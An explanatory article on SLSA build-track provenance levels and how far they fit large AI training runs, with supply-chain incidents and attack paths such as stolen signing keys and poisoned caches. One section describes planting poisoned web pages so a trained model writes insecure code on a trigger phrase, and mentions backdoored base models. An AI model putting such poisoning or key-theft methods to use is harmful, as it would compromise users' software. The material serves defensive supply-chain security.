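# SLSA build track requirements and how far they apply to machine learning training

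## SLSA's model of a build and its three levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is an open specification for protecting software on its way from source code to user. Before anyone runs a program, a machine usually compiles the source code, bundles it with other people's libraries and uploads the result. An attacker who controls that machine, or who has stolen the upload password, can add code that no reviewer has seen. In the SolarWinds attack, one of the cases SLSA's maintainers cite, intruders broke into the build platform and installed an implant that inserted malicious behavior during each build.

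SLSA's remedy is a trustworthy record of origin. SLSA defines an artifact as an immutable piece of data identified by its cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Each artifact comes with provenance, which records what platform produced it, by what process and from what inputs. Provenance is one kind of attestation, a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact, though at the lowest level the provenance may be unsigned. SLSA's maintainers compare the scheme to the food-safety rules that make an ingredient list believable, since the list is useful only if nobody could have swapped the contents or the label. SLSA does not assess whether the software is good or its maker is honest.

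Most of the specification is about software packages, but it defines an artifact as any fixed piece of data. This includes model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, maintains SLSA. Google had long used an internal version before *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) presented the framework to the public in June 2021, the month of version 0.1. Google donated SLSA to OpenSSF the same year. Version 1.0, the first stable release, came out on 19 April 2023, and the Linux Foundation announced it that day in *OpenSSF Announces SLSA Version 1.0 Release* (2023). Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a second track, for source code, to the existing Build track (SLSA, 2025).

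A track is a set of levels for one part of the supply chain. The Build track has three levels, which measure how far an outsider can trust an artifact's provenance. According to SLSA's list of current work, two other tracks, one for dependencies and one for the machines that run builds, were still drafts in late November 2026.

### From parameters to provenance

In a hypothetical but typical case, a volunteer who maintains a small Python library for parsing dates wants to release version 2.4. The code is in a public git repository, and the volunteer builds it on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions, which runs other people's build scripts on its own machines. The volunteer is the producer, meaning the person or organization that owns and releases the artifact. The volunteer is also a tenant of the hosted service, meaning someone who defines the build steps and is by definition untrusted.

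The build begins when the tenant supplies the external parameters, the top-level inputs that define it. Here they are the address of the repository, the tag "v2.4" and the name of a build script. SLSA separates parameters, which are literal values, from dependencies, which are artifacts. The repository's address is therefore a parameter, while the code at that address is a dependency. As a result, the build model has no formal notion of "source".

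The control plane is the part of the build platform that starts each build and produces its provenance, and the tenant has no control over it. The control plane then interprets the parameters, fetches the code and whatever else the build needs at the start, and sets up a build environment, in this case a new virtual machine. Finally, it starts the tenant's script there.

The tenant's steps then run in the environment. The date library's script downloads a packaging tool, runs some tests and bundles the code into an installable file. The platform does not vet these steps, so anyone who can change the script can run anything there. SLSA therefore treats everything in the environment as suspect.

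When the build produces the artifact, the control plane issues the provenance, which gives the file's digest, the platform's identity and the external parameters. The provenance can also list the resolved dependencies, which are the artifacts fetched for or during the build, with their digests where the platform knows them. The platform deletes the virtual machine about four minutes after creating it. The volunteer publishes the file and its provenance on a package registry, the public catalog from which other programmers install libraries.

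SLSA defines two of these terms more broadly than this small example suggests. A build platform consists of all the software, hardware, people and organizations that users must trust to run the build faithfully, including administrators who could tamper with it. In a distributed build, all the machines, containers or virtual machines that run the steps count as a single build environment.

### What each level demands

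Build L0 means the absence of SLSA. The levels above it are cumulative, so an L3 build also satisfies L1 and L2.

| Level | What the producer must do | What the platform must do | Attacker it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Follow a consistent build process; use a platform that meets L1; distribute the provenance | Generate provenance automatically, identifying the artifact by digest and describing who built it, by what process and from what top-level inputs | None. L1 catches honest mistakes, and forging the provenance is trivial |
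| Build L2 | The same, on a hosted platform that meets L2 | Run all steps on hosted infrastructure, not on someone's workstation; generate the provenance in the control plane and sign it | Unsophisticated attackers, and people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired or sued |
| Build L3 | The same, on a hosted platform that meets L3 | Isolate builds from one another, even within one project; keep the signing key out of reach of the tenant's steps; generate or verify the provenance in the control plane | Most attackers, including other tenants, insiders at the producer and thieves of credentials, who would all need to exploit a vulnerability in the platform |

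The producer's requirements barely change from one level to the next. Moving up a level mostly means choosing a better platform, and whoever runs that platform does the hard engineering. SLSA divides the work this way deliberately, since one of its guiding principles is to establish trust in a small number of platforms through slow and expensive human review, and then use software to check the many artifacts those platforms produce.

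At L1, a dishonest insider on the date library's team could build a doctored file on a laptop and write its provenance in a text editor. L2 prevents this because the hosted service writes and signs the provenance. But L2 requires only that the platform have some control against tampering by tenants, with no minimum strength, so a cleverly written build script might still get access to the signing key. L3 requires strong resistance to such tampering. The key must be kept in a secure management system that the tenant's build steps cannot reach, and the provenance must list every external parameter.

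L3 also requires builds to be isolated, meaning free of outside influence that the build itself did not request. An isolated build may still use the network. Isolation includes running in an ephemeral environment, which the platform provisions fresh for each build so that nothing persists from an earlier one. These rules apply even between builds of the same project.

Even L3, the highest level, has limits. SLSA describes its aim as "ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely", and it does not stop a producer from running a careless one. It also does not protect against the platform's own administrators. A level applies only to one artifact and the build that made it. The artifact's dependencies have their own levels, so an L3 package can contain an L0 library.

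### Checking an artifact

Provenance is useful only if someone checks it. The registry can check it when a producer uploads a package, the user's installation tool can check it before installing the package, or an independent monitor can check collections of packages and publish the results. SLSA recommends the same three-step procedure for all of them.

The first check covers the signature and the platform. The verifier (whoever does the checking) keeps a list of the platforms it recognizes, with each platform's public key and the highest level it will grant that platform. It confirms that a recognized key signed the provenance and that the digest in the provenance matches the file's digest. Then it looks up the platform's level in the list. Each verifier keeps its own list, so a skeptical verifier may grant only L2 to a platform that advertises L3.

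In the second step, the verifier compares the provenance with its expectations, the values it requires before it accepts an artifact under a given name. These cover at least the platform, the official source repository, the type of build and the external parameters. The verifier can allow some parameters, such as a version tag, to vary between releases where this is safe. If the provenance contains a parameter the verifier does not recognize, it should reject the artifact.

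This step matters because a malicious build can have an accurate record. Suppose a thief steals the volunteer's upload password, copies the date library's repository, adds a back door to the copy and builds it on the same hosted service. The signature and the L3 rating are both genuine, because the service ran that build and recorded it correctly. The repository address in the external parameters reveals the attack, because it points to the copy. Without expectations to compare the record against, a verifier would accept the build.

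SLSA describes three models for setting expectations. In the first, "trust on first use", the verifier accepts the first version it sees and raises an alarm when a later version's provenance differs. In the second, the producer states the expectations over a channel that an attacker cannot quietly alter. In the third, the package name is permanently tied to a repository, which defines everything else, as in the Go programming language. All three need the producer to build in much the same way each time, which is why L1 requires the producer to follow a consistent process.

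The third step, checking the resolved dependencies by the same method, is optional. SLSA does not require the list of dependencies to be complete. Even with a complete list, a verifier would have to stop somewhere, because each compiler was built by an older one and the chain eventually reaches a compiler with no provenance.

### Four assumptions

The date library's build has four properties so ordinary that they usually go unmentioned. It was short, taking four minutes from the first parameter to the finished file. It was scripted, with every step written down before the build began. The tenant started it once, and if it had crashed halfway, the volunteer would have discarded the partial output and started over. No person intervened between the start and the finished artifact.

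These assumptions are in question when the "build" is the training of a large AI model. A requirement developed for builds that meet an assumption may or may not depend on it, so each requirement has to be examined separately.

### What a large training run looks like

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model predicts text well. At each step, thousands of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) process a batch of text, calculate how the weights should change, combine their results and apply the change together. Because the chips work in sync, one faulty chip or cable can halt the entire job.

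Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model weights and training state from which a run can resume. The training state includes the optimizer's running statistics, which govern the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the seeds of the random number generators. *MoFa* (2025), a study of pretraining performance, lists hardware, network and software faults as reasons for interruption, along with "necessary human interventions" such as tuning the settings that control learning.

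Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such run in detail. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, or weights, which the company released for anyone to download. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training, lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. The job recovered 103 times, roughly once every five hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first resumed step, and the run then needed about another half hour to get back near full speed. The system saved a full checkpoint of 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps. Steps that survive in the final model took up 77.0% of the elapsed time. The rest included time lost to faults and 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else.

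People were involved throughout. Two engineers were always on call, in 24-hour shifts, and recorded each failure, restart and fix in a shared logbook. Reflection AI had prepared the launch much as a software company prepares a release, with a prebuilt image and a branch of the code. The branch was supposed to stay unchanged during the run, but for the last 20% of the steps, staff carried out a planned relaunch with the infrastructure fixes they had accumulated. The productive share of the time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. After pretraining, the company ran two rounds of "midtraining" and later about four weeks of reinforcement learning on some 10,500 GPUs. During the reinforcement learning, it resized the training job across five configurations without losing the job's state.

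Other operators report similar interruptions. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs with productive time as high as 97%. It also plots ten days of a job on about 1,000 GPUs, a period that contains 28 separate runs. Some of the interruptions were due to faults, and others to deliberate changes to the training method. Wan and colleagues call such training "akin to a scientific experiment". Across all of ByteDance's language model training over three months, they counted 9,582 manual restarts to adjust code or data during training, which made up 17.3% of all recorded incidents.

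Smaller clusters are not much more stable. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a 504-GPU cluster whose operators logged 224 multi-node training sessions in 73 days. For comparison, it cites Meta's 2024 figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 older-generation GPUs.

### The example run

The worked examples use an invented training run, called "the example run", because real runs have awkward numbers and incomplete records. In the example run, a company trains a language model for 60 days on 1,000 nodes. Each node is a server with eight accelerators, so there are 8,000 accelerators in total, a number between the size of Beam's pretraining cluster and that of ByteDance's three-month job. The run saves a checkpoint every hour, 1,440 in all. If each checkpoint were as large as one of Beam's, together they would take up about 11 petabytes.

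The scheduler launches the job 101 times, including 100 restarts. Of the restarts, 98 follow faults and two are deliberate. Midway through the run, staff lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) after training becomes unstable, and some days later they change the mixture of training data. Both times the run continues from the latest checkpoint with the new configuration. On day 60 the company releases the weights from the last checkpoint.

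In SLSA's terms, the company is the producer, its training team is the tenant, and the released weights are the artifact. If the whole run counts as one build, the 1,000 nodes together are its build environment.

One restart every 14.4 hours is a low rate compared with Beam's. But when checkpoints are an hour apart, a fault at a random moment destroys half an hour of work on average, so 98 faults force the company to repeat about 49 hours of training.

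## Threats the build levels cover and threats they leave out

The Build levels protect against an attacker who wants to put unofficial behavior into an artifact without anyone noticing. Verifiers accept only artifacts whose provenance matches their expectations, so this attacker needs a harmful artifact whose provenance also matches them.

### The attacker's goal

Suppose a build with external parameters P would produce an artifact with digest X, and a build with different parameters P′ would produce one with digest Y. SLSA formally defines the attacker's goal as getting provenance that lists P as the parameters that produced Y.

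For the date library, P consists of the official repository, the tag "v2.4" and the name of the build script, and X is the digest of the genuine file. P′ names the thief's copy of the repository, and Y is the digest of the file with the back door. The thief failed because the platform correctly recorded that Y came from P′. To succeed, the thief would have to interfere with a genuine build so that it produces the file with the back door, or build from the copy and falsify the record to show P.

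This definition treats P as if it fixed X, which is a simplification even for ordinary software. A build script may download whichever version of a tool is newest that day, or write the current time into the file. SLSA does not require builds to be reproducible, that is, to produce bit-for-bit identical output from the same inputs. Still, anyone who repeats the date library's build will probably get the same file, or one with a few easily explained differences.

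Training is less predictable. In the example run, 8,000 accelerators combine rounded numbers at every step, and the sum can depend slightly on the order in which they add them. These differences grow as training continues. If the company ran the same configuration again, it would probably get a model of similar quality, but with different weights and therefore a different digest. P leads to a range of possible digests, and nobody can predict which one is X.

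The definition still works as a claim about history. Provenance that ties P to Y is true if a run that started with P, free of interference, produced Y. But the verifier loses a way of checking the claim. With a reproducible build, a second platform can repeat the work and compare digests. Even if somebody could afford to repeat a training run for another 60 days on 8,000 accelerators, a mismatch would prove nothing. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), describes deterministic builds as much harder to achieve in machine learning, where training often consists of improvised steps spread over several systems. The verifier therefore has to rely on the platform that observed the original run.

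An insider could also exploit a loophole by running a short fine-tuning job (further training on a smaller dataset) twenty times with the same P and no fixed random seed, then releasing the worst-behaved model. The provenance would be true, and SLSA's definition would not count this as an attack, because P did produce that model.

### Threats A to I

SLSA labels threats by where they occur in the supply chain. The table gives a known case of each, and the level or check that deals with it.

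| Threat | Known case | Level or check |
|---|---|---|
| A. The producer intends harm | SpySheriff, malicious software sold as anti-spyware | None |
| B. Someone submits a bad change to the source | SushiSwap, where a contractor redirected cryptocurrency | Source track; its L4 requires two-person review |
| C. Someone subverts the system that stores the source | PHP, where an attacker added two commits through its git server | Consumer's judgment of that system; none for exploited vulnerabilities |
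| D. Someone builds from unofficial source or parameters | The Great Suspender, which did not come from its purported source | Expectations, using provenance from Build L1 up |
| E. Someone tampers with the build or forges its provenance | SolarWinds | Build L2 for basic forgery; Build L3 for interference by other builds, stolen signing keys and poisoned caches |
| F. Someone uploads an artifact that the official build did not make | Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials | Build L1 for missing provenance or a wrong digest; Build L2 for altered provenance; expectations for a wrong platform |
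| G. Someone replaces the artifact on its way to the user | Package mirrors that a researcher ran to show the danger | As for F, but the consumer must do the checking |
| H. The user picks the wrong package | A look-alike of Browserify | Build L2 and expectations if a public package copies an internal name; none for look-alike names |
| I. The user runs the software unsafely | Default passwords left in place | None |

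The Build track mainly covers threats D to G. Its L1 protections work only if the attacker does not tamper with the provenance, since unsigned provenance is easy to forge.

### Why a tenant may report the digest

Even at L3, the tenant's own build steps may supply the digest of their output, and the control plane does not have to check that they produced a file with that digest. This looks like a serious gap, because the digest links the provenance to the artifact.

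SLSA's maintainers argue that it does no harm, because any build can "produce" any file by copying it from input to output. Suppose the genuine date library has the digest abcdef, and a build from the thief's repository falsely reports the same digest. The resulting provenance ties the thief's repository to a harmless file. A verifier rejects that record because the repository is wrong, and the genuine provenance remains valid. The thief could have got the same useless record honestly, by copying the file. (Copying requires the file itself and not just its digest, but the maintainers know of no way to exploit this difference.)

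False provenance would be more dangerous if it linked the official parameters to the doctored file. The thief could create it only from inside a build that the platform had started with those parameters. But anyone who controls the steps of that build can already make it output the doctored file, so reporting a false digest gives the attacker no extra advantage.

A supposed training script could download another company's model weights and write them out unchanged, and the build platform could still issue valid provenance for them. The provenance would show which script ran but not whether any training took place, so a verifier would have to read the script to find out.

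### What SLSA excludes, and why

Build controls don't protect consumers from a producer who intends harm. SLSA's maintainers advise consumers to look for other reasons to trust the producer, such as a large group of active users who might spot bad code, or a company's legal and reputational reasons to avoid causing harm. They call this "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

The specification also does not cover attacks that deceive reviewers. The Source track can require two people to approve every change, but they may collude, or one may approve without reading. An attacker may also submit a "bugdoor", code that looks benign but isn't. A producer can ask for more reviewers or more senior ones, but with diminishing returns.

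Typosquatting means registering a name that resembles a popular package's name. Expectations are tied to a package name, and the look-alike has its own name, repository and accurate provenance. It can therefore pass every check even though the user meant to request a different package. SLSA's maintainers hope only that a link to the source will deter some attackers and help investigators.

Availability is a secondary concern for SLSA, and the current version has no requirements for it. A producer can withdraw a package without warning, as happened with Mimemagic, a library that other projects depended on. A producer can also delete the source after a build, which leaves accurate provenance pointing to code that nobody can inspect.

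The levels do not cover compromise of the build platform. The maintainers consider some trusted base unavoidable, because every check relies on a key or machine that the verifier has decided to trust. Each verifier must therefore assess the platform, including how well it guards against abuse by its administrators.

### Why the levels are not transitive

Compromised dependencies are a larger gap, because anything in the build environment that can influence the output counts as a build dependency. SLSA's example is a tampered copy of tar, a common archiving tool, that inserts a back door into every program it packs. Apart from the optional check on dependencies, version 1.2 does not explicitly address such attacks.

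SLSA rates each artifact independently of its dependencies, so an artifact can reach L3 even if its dependencies have not. Under a transitive rule, all its dependencies would have to reach L3 too. A date library, for example, would have to wait for its packaging tool, which would have to wait for its own libraries, and so on back to the first compilers. The maintainers rejected this rule because it would force everyone to begin at the far end of the chain, with what they consider the least risky components, and would block progress everywhere else. With independent ratings, each project can improve immediately, and consumers can start with the dependencies that worry them most. The maintainers say they learned this from deploying other security controls at Google.

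A verifier can summarize the checks it has completed in a Verification Summary Attestation, a signed record that gives the artifact's own level and can count its dependencies at each level. SLSA's sample lists five dependencies at L3, seven at L2 and one at L1. These counts do not identify the L1 dependency, which could be a spelling list or the compiler.

### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds intruders achieved almost exactly the goal in SLSA's definition, because their implant changed the output of official builds. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, this put back doors in the networks of thousands of companies and the US government. If the company's platform had met only L2, it would probably have signed provenance linking the official parameters to the altered software.

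L3 would have made the attack harder, depending on where the implant was. A fresh environment for each build removes an implant on the machine where the build steps run. It does not remove one in the control plane, or in the master image from which the platform creates every environment. In those cases the intruder has compromised the platform, and L3 does not cover that. SLSA's maintainers claim only that higher levels make it "more difficult" to forge provenance and to persist.

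### Shai-Hulud and the draft Dependency track

Shai-Hulud is a self-spreading program, or worm, that attacked npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The security company Sygnia dates its first appearance to September 2025, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026). Attackers first compromise the maintainer of a popular package, usually by phishing or through a weakness in the release process, and publish a malicious version. Installing that version automatically runs a script that searches the machine for passwords and access tokens. The worm uses stolen publishing credentials to infect more packages. Some victims use their own packages internally, so they can reinfect a system they have just rebuilt.

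The Build levels stop only part of this attack. If the worm uploads a package directly with a stolen token, a registry that requires provenance from the package's usual build platform can reject it. But an infected dependency can still run its install script inside a build that fully meets L3. Isolation does not prevent this, because the build requested the package. L3 keeps the platform's signing key out of the script's reach, but the script can still get at any cloud passwords and publishing tokens that the tenant brought into the environment.

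Later versions of the worm got valid provenance for the malicious packages they published. On 11 May 2026, "Mini Shai-Hulud" published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries, in about six minutes, VentureBeat reported. These packages carried valid Build L3 provenance because the attacker had abused the project's legitimate release pipeline, according to the security company StepSecurity in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. StepSecurity adds that provenance confirms which pipeline made an artifact, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

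SLSA's *Dependency Track*, a working draft, addresses the worm at the point where an organization takes in third-party software. Most open-source projects publish no provenance, so checking every layer of dependencies is rarely possible. The draft has the organization create its own record for each package it admits. At L1, the record identifies the package. At L2, packages, including those that other packages pull in, come through one configured platform, which checks their digests and any publisher's signature, then signs the record.

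L3 contains the specific defenses against Shai-Hulud. The organization must block every route that bypasses intake, for example with firewall rules that stop build machines from reaching public registries. No process that runs a package's code may have access to the key that signs the records. No package may affect the intake of another, which an organization can ensure by never running install scripts during intake or by using a separate, disposable environment for each package. SLSA's draft record format has a field for each of these two kinds of isolation.

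These rules protect the records but do not by themselves keep infected packages out. The track leaves malware scans, deny-lists and waiting periods to each organization. From L2 up, it requires only that the record include whichever admission policies the organization applied, although the draft is slightly inconsistent because its summary of L3 still lists a deny-list, a malware feed and a minimum package age. An infected TanStack release with valid provenance could therefore have passed an L3 intake platform that had no further policies. A seven-day waiting period, one of the draft's examples, would have helped if someone had discovered the infection within the week.

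### Threats to a training run

Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as a build, with the code, training framework and datasets as inputs and the model as output. On that view, most attacks on a training run correspond to threats SLSA already lists.

Swapping the training code can fall under different SLSA threats, depending on how the attacker does it. Launching the example run from an unofficial copy of the repository is threat D, which can be detected from the repository address in the provenance. Breaking into the build environment from another job and changing the code there is threat E, which L3 is meant to prevent. If an employee gets the change into the official repository, the build is correct and only source review can help.

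Altered weights are the easiest threat to cover. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an insider who overwrites a few weights to change a model's behavior. If this happens after the training run, the file's digest no longer matches the one in the signed provenance. Google was adopting signed provenance for its models partly for this reason. Comparing digests takes little effort and works however long the training took. It does not help against a related attack, typosquatting. In the white paper's example, researchers modified a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name.

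SLSA's protection against a malicious developer depends on what the developer controls. If the developer can only start runs and upload files, the checks for threats D and F apply. If the developer can write to the official repository, their changes face whatever review the company requires. If the company's leadership is complicit, the attack falls under threat A, which SLSA does not defend against.

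A backdoored base model is a dependency threat. Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else trained. Checking the base model's provenance can reveal whether an attacker altered it after release, but if the original producer trained the back door into it, the base model and every model derived from it can have perfect provenance. The draft Dependency track might at least record that a company took in the base model. The draft defines a dependency broadly enough to cover any file that has a digest and that a builder can take in, but its scope section mentions only software artifacts, so it is unclear whether the track applies to models and datasets.

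### Poisoned data in a perfect L3 build

Poisoned data is training data that an attacker has planted or altered to change what the model learns. Suppose that, months before the example run, an attacker puts several hundred pages on websites that the company's crawler visits. Training on these pages makes a model write insecure code whenever a rare phrase appears. The crawler collects them, the cleaning software misses them, and the company freezes the dataset and records its digest.

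The company then trains on a platform that meets every L3 requirement. The control plane starts the run with the official configuration, nothing interferes with the run, and the platform signs accurate provenance. A verifier finds a recognized key, a matching digest for the weights, and the expected repository and parameters. If the verifier also performs the optional check on dependencies, the dataset's digest matches too, because the data was poisoned before anyone computed the digest. The released model contains the attacker's back door, even though nobody forged anything and, in SLSA's terms, P did produce the artifact.

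If the attacker had changed the dataset after the company froze it, comparing digests could have caught the substitution. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend giving each cleaned or transformed dataset its own provenance, linked to that of the original, so that investigators can find the step where an insider added bad data. They also write that SLSA and Google's internal forerunner of it "address nearly every risk" in their paper, with data catalogs covering the rest. This overstates the protection against data that was bad before the company collected it, because a catalog can identify the dataset, but the company still needs some other way to discover the poison.

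Provenance is more useful after someone discovers a flaw in a dataset or base model. Chuvakin (2025) argues in *Same same but also different*, Google's guidance on AI supply chains, that provenance lets a company find the models that used a flawed dataset or a vulnerable base model. The company can search its records for the dataset's digest, list the models trained on that dataset, and then look for models fine-tuned from those. Without such records, it would have to examine every model, and Chaudhuri and colleagues note that people cannot predict a model's behavior by inspecting its weights.

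Such a search works only if the records include the data, and even L3 does not require a complete list of dependencies. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open whether provenance should name only the dataset or commit cryptographically to every example in it. A record of every example could show whether a model had trained on a particular poisoned page, but it would be larger and take more work to produce.

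Detailed records could also shorten repairs. The date library's volunteer can remove a bad dependency and rebuild in four minutes, while the company might have to repeat 60 days of training. The example run changed its data mixture partway through. If the poisoned pages were only in the second mixture, and the company recorded when it switched, it could resume training from the last checkpoint before the switch.

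## Provenance generated and signed outside the tenant's reach

Such searches and repairs depend on records that the attacker could not have written. SLSA requires provenance to exist at Build L1, be authentic at L2 and be unforgeable at L3. It describes each degree by the provenance's completeness (what information it contains), authenticity (how firmly a verifier can tie it to the platform) and accuracy (how well the process that generates it resists tampering from inside the build).

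| | Exists (L1) | Authentic (L2) | Unforgeable (L3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Best effort. It must identify the output by digest and describe its production, but a few fields may be missing if they cost too much to collect | Should be complete, but may miss some external parameters | Must list every external parameter; the list of dependencies is still best effort |
| Authenticity | No requirement | Verifiers must be able to confirm which platform issued the record and that nobody has changed it since, normally through a digital signature | The same, with the signing key in a secure management system that only the platform's service account can use |
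| Accuracy | No requirement | The control plane must generate the record from the platform's own data, with some control against tampering by tenants | The control plane must generate or verify every field, and the record must strongly resist forgery by tenants |
| What the tenant may supply | Anything | Names and digests of outputs, and any optional field | Names and digests of outputs; the rule for optional fields is unclear |

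The required fields are the type of build, the external parameters and the platform's identity, and they are the same at L2 and L3. The list of resolved dependencies is optional, so a build script may write it at L2. SLSA recommends that platforms document any field that tenants generate. It is unclear whether tenants may also write optional fields at L3. The L3 requirement forbids the tenant's steps from altering any field "except as noted" under L2. The exceptions there cover optional fields in general, but the one example refers only to L2.

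Version 0.1 called the top degree "non-falsifiable". Chainguard's *What is SLSA?* reproduces the old wording, which required that the platform's users be unable to falsify provenance. The current version requires strong resistance to falsification, which is more realistic because nobody can promise that a platform has no exploitable flaw.

### A signing key inside the build environment

Suppose a hosted service signs every customer's provenance with the same key, and copies that key into each build environment so the build's last step can sign the record. The thief from the earlier example opens an ordinary account and starts a build of an unrelated project. The build script runs on the machine that holds the key, so it can copy the key from disk or memory and send it out over the network.

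On a laptop, the thief then adds the back door to the date library and computes the digest of the doctored file. The thief writes provenance that lists the official repository, the tag "v2.4" and the correct build script, and signs it with the copied key. The thief has now tied P to Y without interfering with the genuine build. A verifier finds a recognized key, a matching digest and the expected parameters, and accepts the file.

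Giving each job its own key limits the damage, because the thief must get code into the date library's own build. But an infected packaging tool running in that build could sign false parameters, or files the build never produced, while the key remained valid.

The attack on TanStack in May 2026 was close to this. Several reports described the malicious packages as carrying valid L3 provenance, but the platform that built them met only L2, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The attacker's code got into the release job through a poisoned cache and extracted a token proving the job's identity from the memory of the process running the job. It used the token to get signatures and publish straight to npm, bypassing the workflow's conditions for publishing. A credential that can obtain signatures is nearly as useful as a long-lived key, so the attacker did not need to steal such a key.

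OWASP's slide deck *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* suggests testing for L3 by checking whether an attacker with full control of a build job could still produce a trusted attestation. Taken literally, this test is stricter than SLSA, because an attacker who controls the steps of an L3 build can still get accurate provenance for a doctored file. L3 should prevent the attacker from changing the recorded parameters or signing a record without the platform.

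### Moving the signature out of the job

The most direct design puts a signing service in the control plane. When the build ends, the build machine reports the names and digests of its outputs. The service adds the parameters with which it started the build and the platform's identity, then signs the record. The build machine cannot access the signing key. SLSA's questions for assessing a platform include whether the control plane shares disk partitions with build environments, since a shared partition could expose the key.

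Tekton Chains instead observes build pipelines from outside. Tekton runs these pipelines on Kubernetes, a system that schedules containers across a cluster of machines. Google's *Verifiable Supply Chain Metadata for Tekton* (2021), which introduced Chains, notes that the observer can run in a separate trust domain. Red Hat's *Attestations, Tekton Chains & Enterprise Contract with TAS* explains that without a separate observer, a pipeline would attest to its own build and could omit or falsify data. When a run finishes, Chains takes a snapshot of it, converts the snapshot to provenance, and signs and uploads the result.

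Chains still relies on the tenant for some of its facts. Tekton's *SLSA Provenance* describes "type hints", specially named values from which Chains reads a run's inputs and outputs. The tenant's own steps can write these values. In one of the document's examples, a step called "dummy-clone" fetches nothing but prints a repository address and a commit, which Chains would list as an input. SLSA allows the tenant to supply output digests and, at L2, dependencies. But a verifier who looked for the official repository in a type hint could accept the thief's build, because the thief's script can print any address.

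Tekton plans to sign each task's results with a workload identity, a credential that belongs to the running job, so that Chains can verify them. Tekton marks this feature as not yet functional. The signature would show which task wrote a hint, but a "dummy-clone" step could still write a false one.

Early users of this design did not claim the top level. Google's *Distroless Builds Are Now SLSA 2* (2021) includes the record of a build in which one step wrote the digests of the finished container images. Google listed non-falsifiable provenance and isolated builds as remaining work for level 3. FRSCA, a sample build platform that uses Chains, counted its provenance as generated by the service but also listed "non-falsifiable" as in progress.

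### When GitHub's attestations reach L3

On GitHub Actions, signing normally happens inside the job. A signing step requests a token from GitHub that describes the job, including its repository, commit and workflow file (the file that defines the job's steps). The step sends the token to Sigstore, an open-source signing project, which checks it and issues a short-lived certificate containing the same facts. The step then signs the provenance with the certificate's private key.

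According to Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations*, a post by a developer who has worked on an L3 alternative, the design stops at L2 because that key is in the same virtual machine as the tenant's other steps. Those steps could use the key to sign false provenance, but they cannot change the certificate, so GitHub's verification tool checks the certificate instead. Some people call this "L2+". Facts not in the certificate, such as values a person enters when starting the workflow, remain unprotected. For a training job, those values might include the dataset and the learning rate.

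GitHub's current documentation gives the same rating. According to *Artifact attestations*, attestations alone provide Build L2, and reusable workflows can provide the isolation needed for L3. A reusable workflow is a shared set of build steps that many repositories can call, and it runs on different virtual machines from the workflow that calls it. The same page describes provenance as "unfalsifiable" without mentioning a level, which is confusing because the term is close to the old name for the L3 requirement.

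GitHub tells users to move both the build steps and the signing into the reusable workflow, then to verify which workflow signed the result. This check is easy to miss because GitHub's verification command requires only an owner or repository name. A consumer who does not also specify the approved workflow could accept an attestation from an ordinary L2 job in the same project.

Even then, L3 depends on how the organization writes the shared workflow. The separate machine protects the key from the calling workflow, but if one job in the shared workflow both runs the project's code and signs the result, an infected packaging tool has the same access to the key as before. Building in one job and signing in another avoids this, although passing files between jobs complicates the workflow. SLSA's maintainers add that a reusable workflow moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the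 shared workflow.

### Storing the key

Chains users can keep the signing key in a Kubernetes secret or a key management service, according to Tekton's *Supply Chain Security*. Tekton (2025) warns that any cluster administrator can read a Kubernetes secret. Storing the key there is hard to reconcile with L3's rule that only the platform's service account may access it, even though L3 does not otherwise defend against administrators.

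A key management service can hold the key and sign on request, so the control plane never handles the key. A hardware security module does the same inside a tamper-resistant device. Neither helps if the build environment contains a credential for requesting signatures, because the tenant's steps could then request any number of them.

Tekton has also demonstrated a way to hide the key from administrators. It ran the Chains controller in a trusted execution environment, an area of a machine that the hardware protects even from the machine's owner. The Kubernetes secret contained only a pointer to the key, which a separate service released after checking measurements of the software inside the protected area.

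### What a sound signature proves

The signature covers only what the control plane could observe, however well the platform protects its key. On 1 June 2026, an attacker compromised at least 32 packages that Red Hat publishes on npm. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack to an employee's compromised GitHub account. The attacker used the account to push "orphan" commits, which are not part of a repository's main history, and so avoided code review. Red Hat's own workflows then built and published the malicious packages with valid provenance.

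Moving the signing key would not have prevented this, because the platform did build that code from that repository. Verifiers might have prevented it by requiring the source commit to be reachable from an official branch, as SLSA suggests, because an orphan commit normally fails that check.

Both runs that published the TanStack packages ended with the status "failure" because a test step caught a problem after the token was already in use. The usual SLSA verification tools do not check that status. SLSA's maintainers say an alert for packages published from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

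### What a cluster scheduler can observe

In the example run, the control plane would consist of a signing service, the controls on the company's storage, and the cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to nodes and starts them. The training team must not be able to control any of these. The scheduler and the storage system have direct access to some facts about training, so they can record them without relying on the training script.

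| Subject | What the control plane can record itself | What only the training script can report |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The digest of the container image that it starts on each node | Code that the script loads or changes after it starts |
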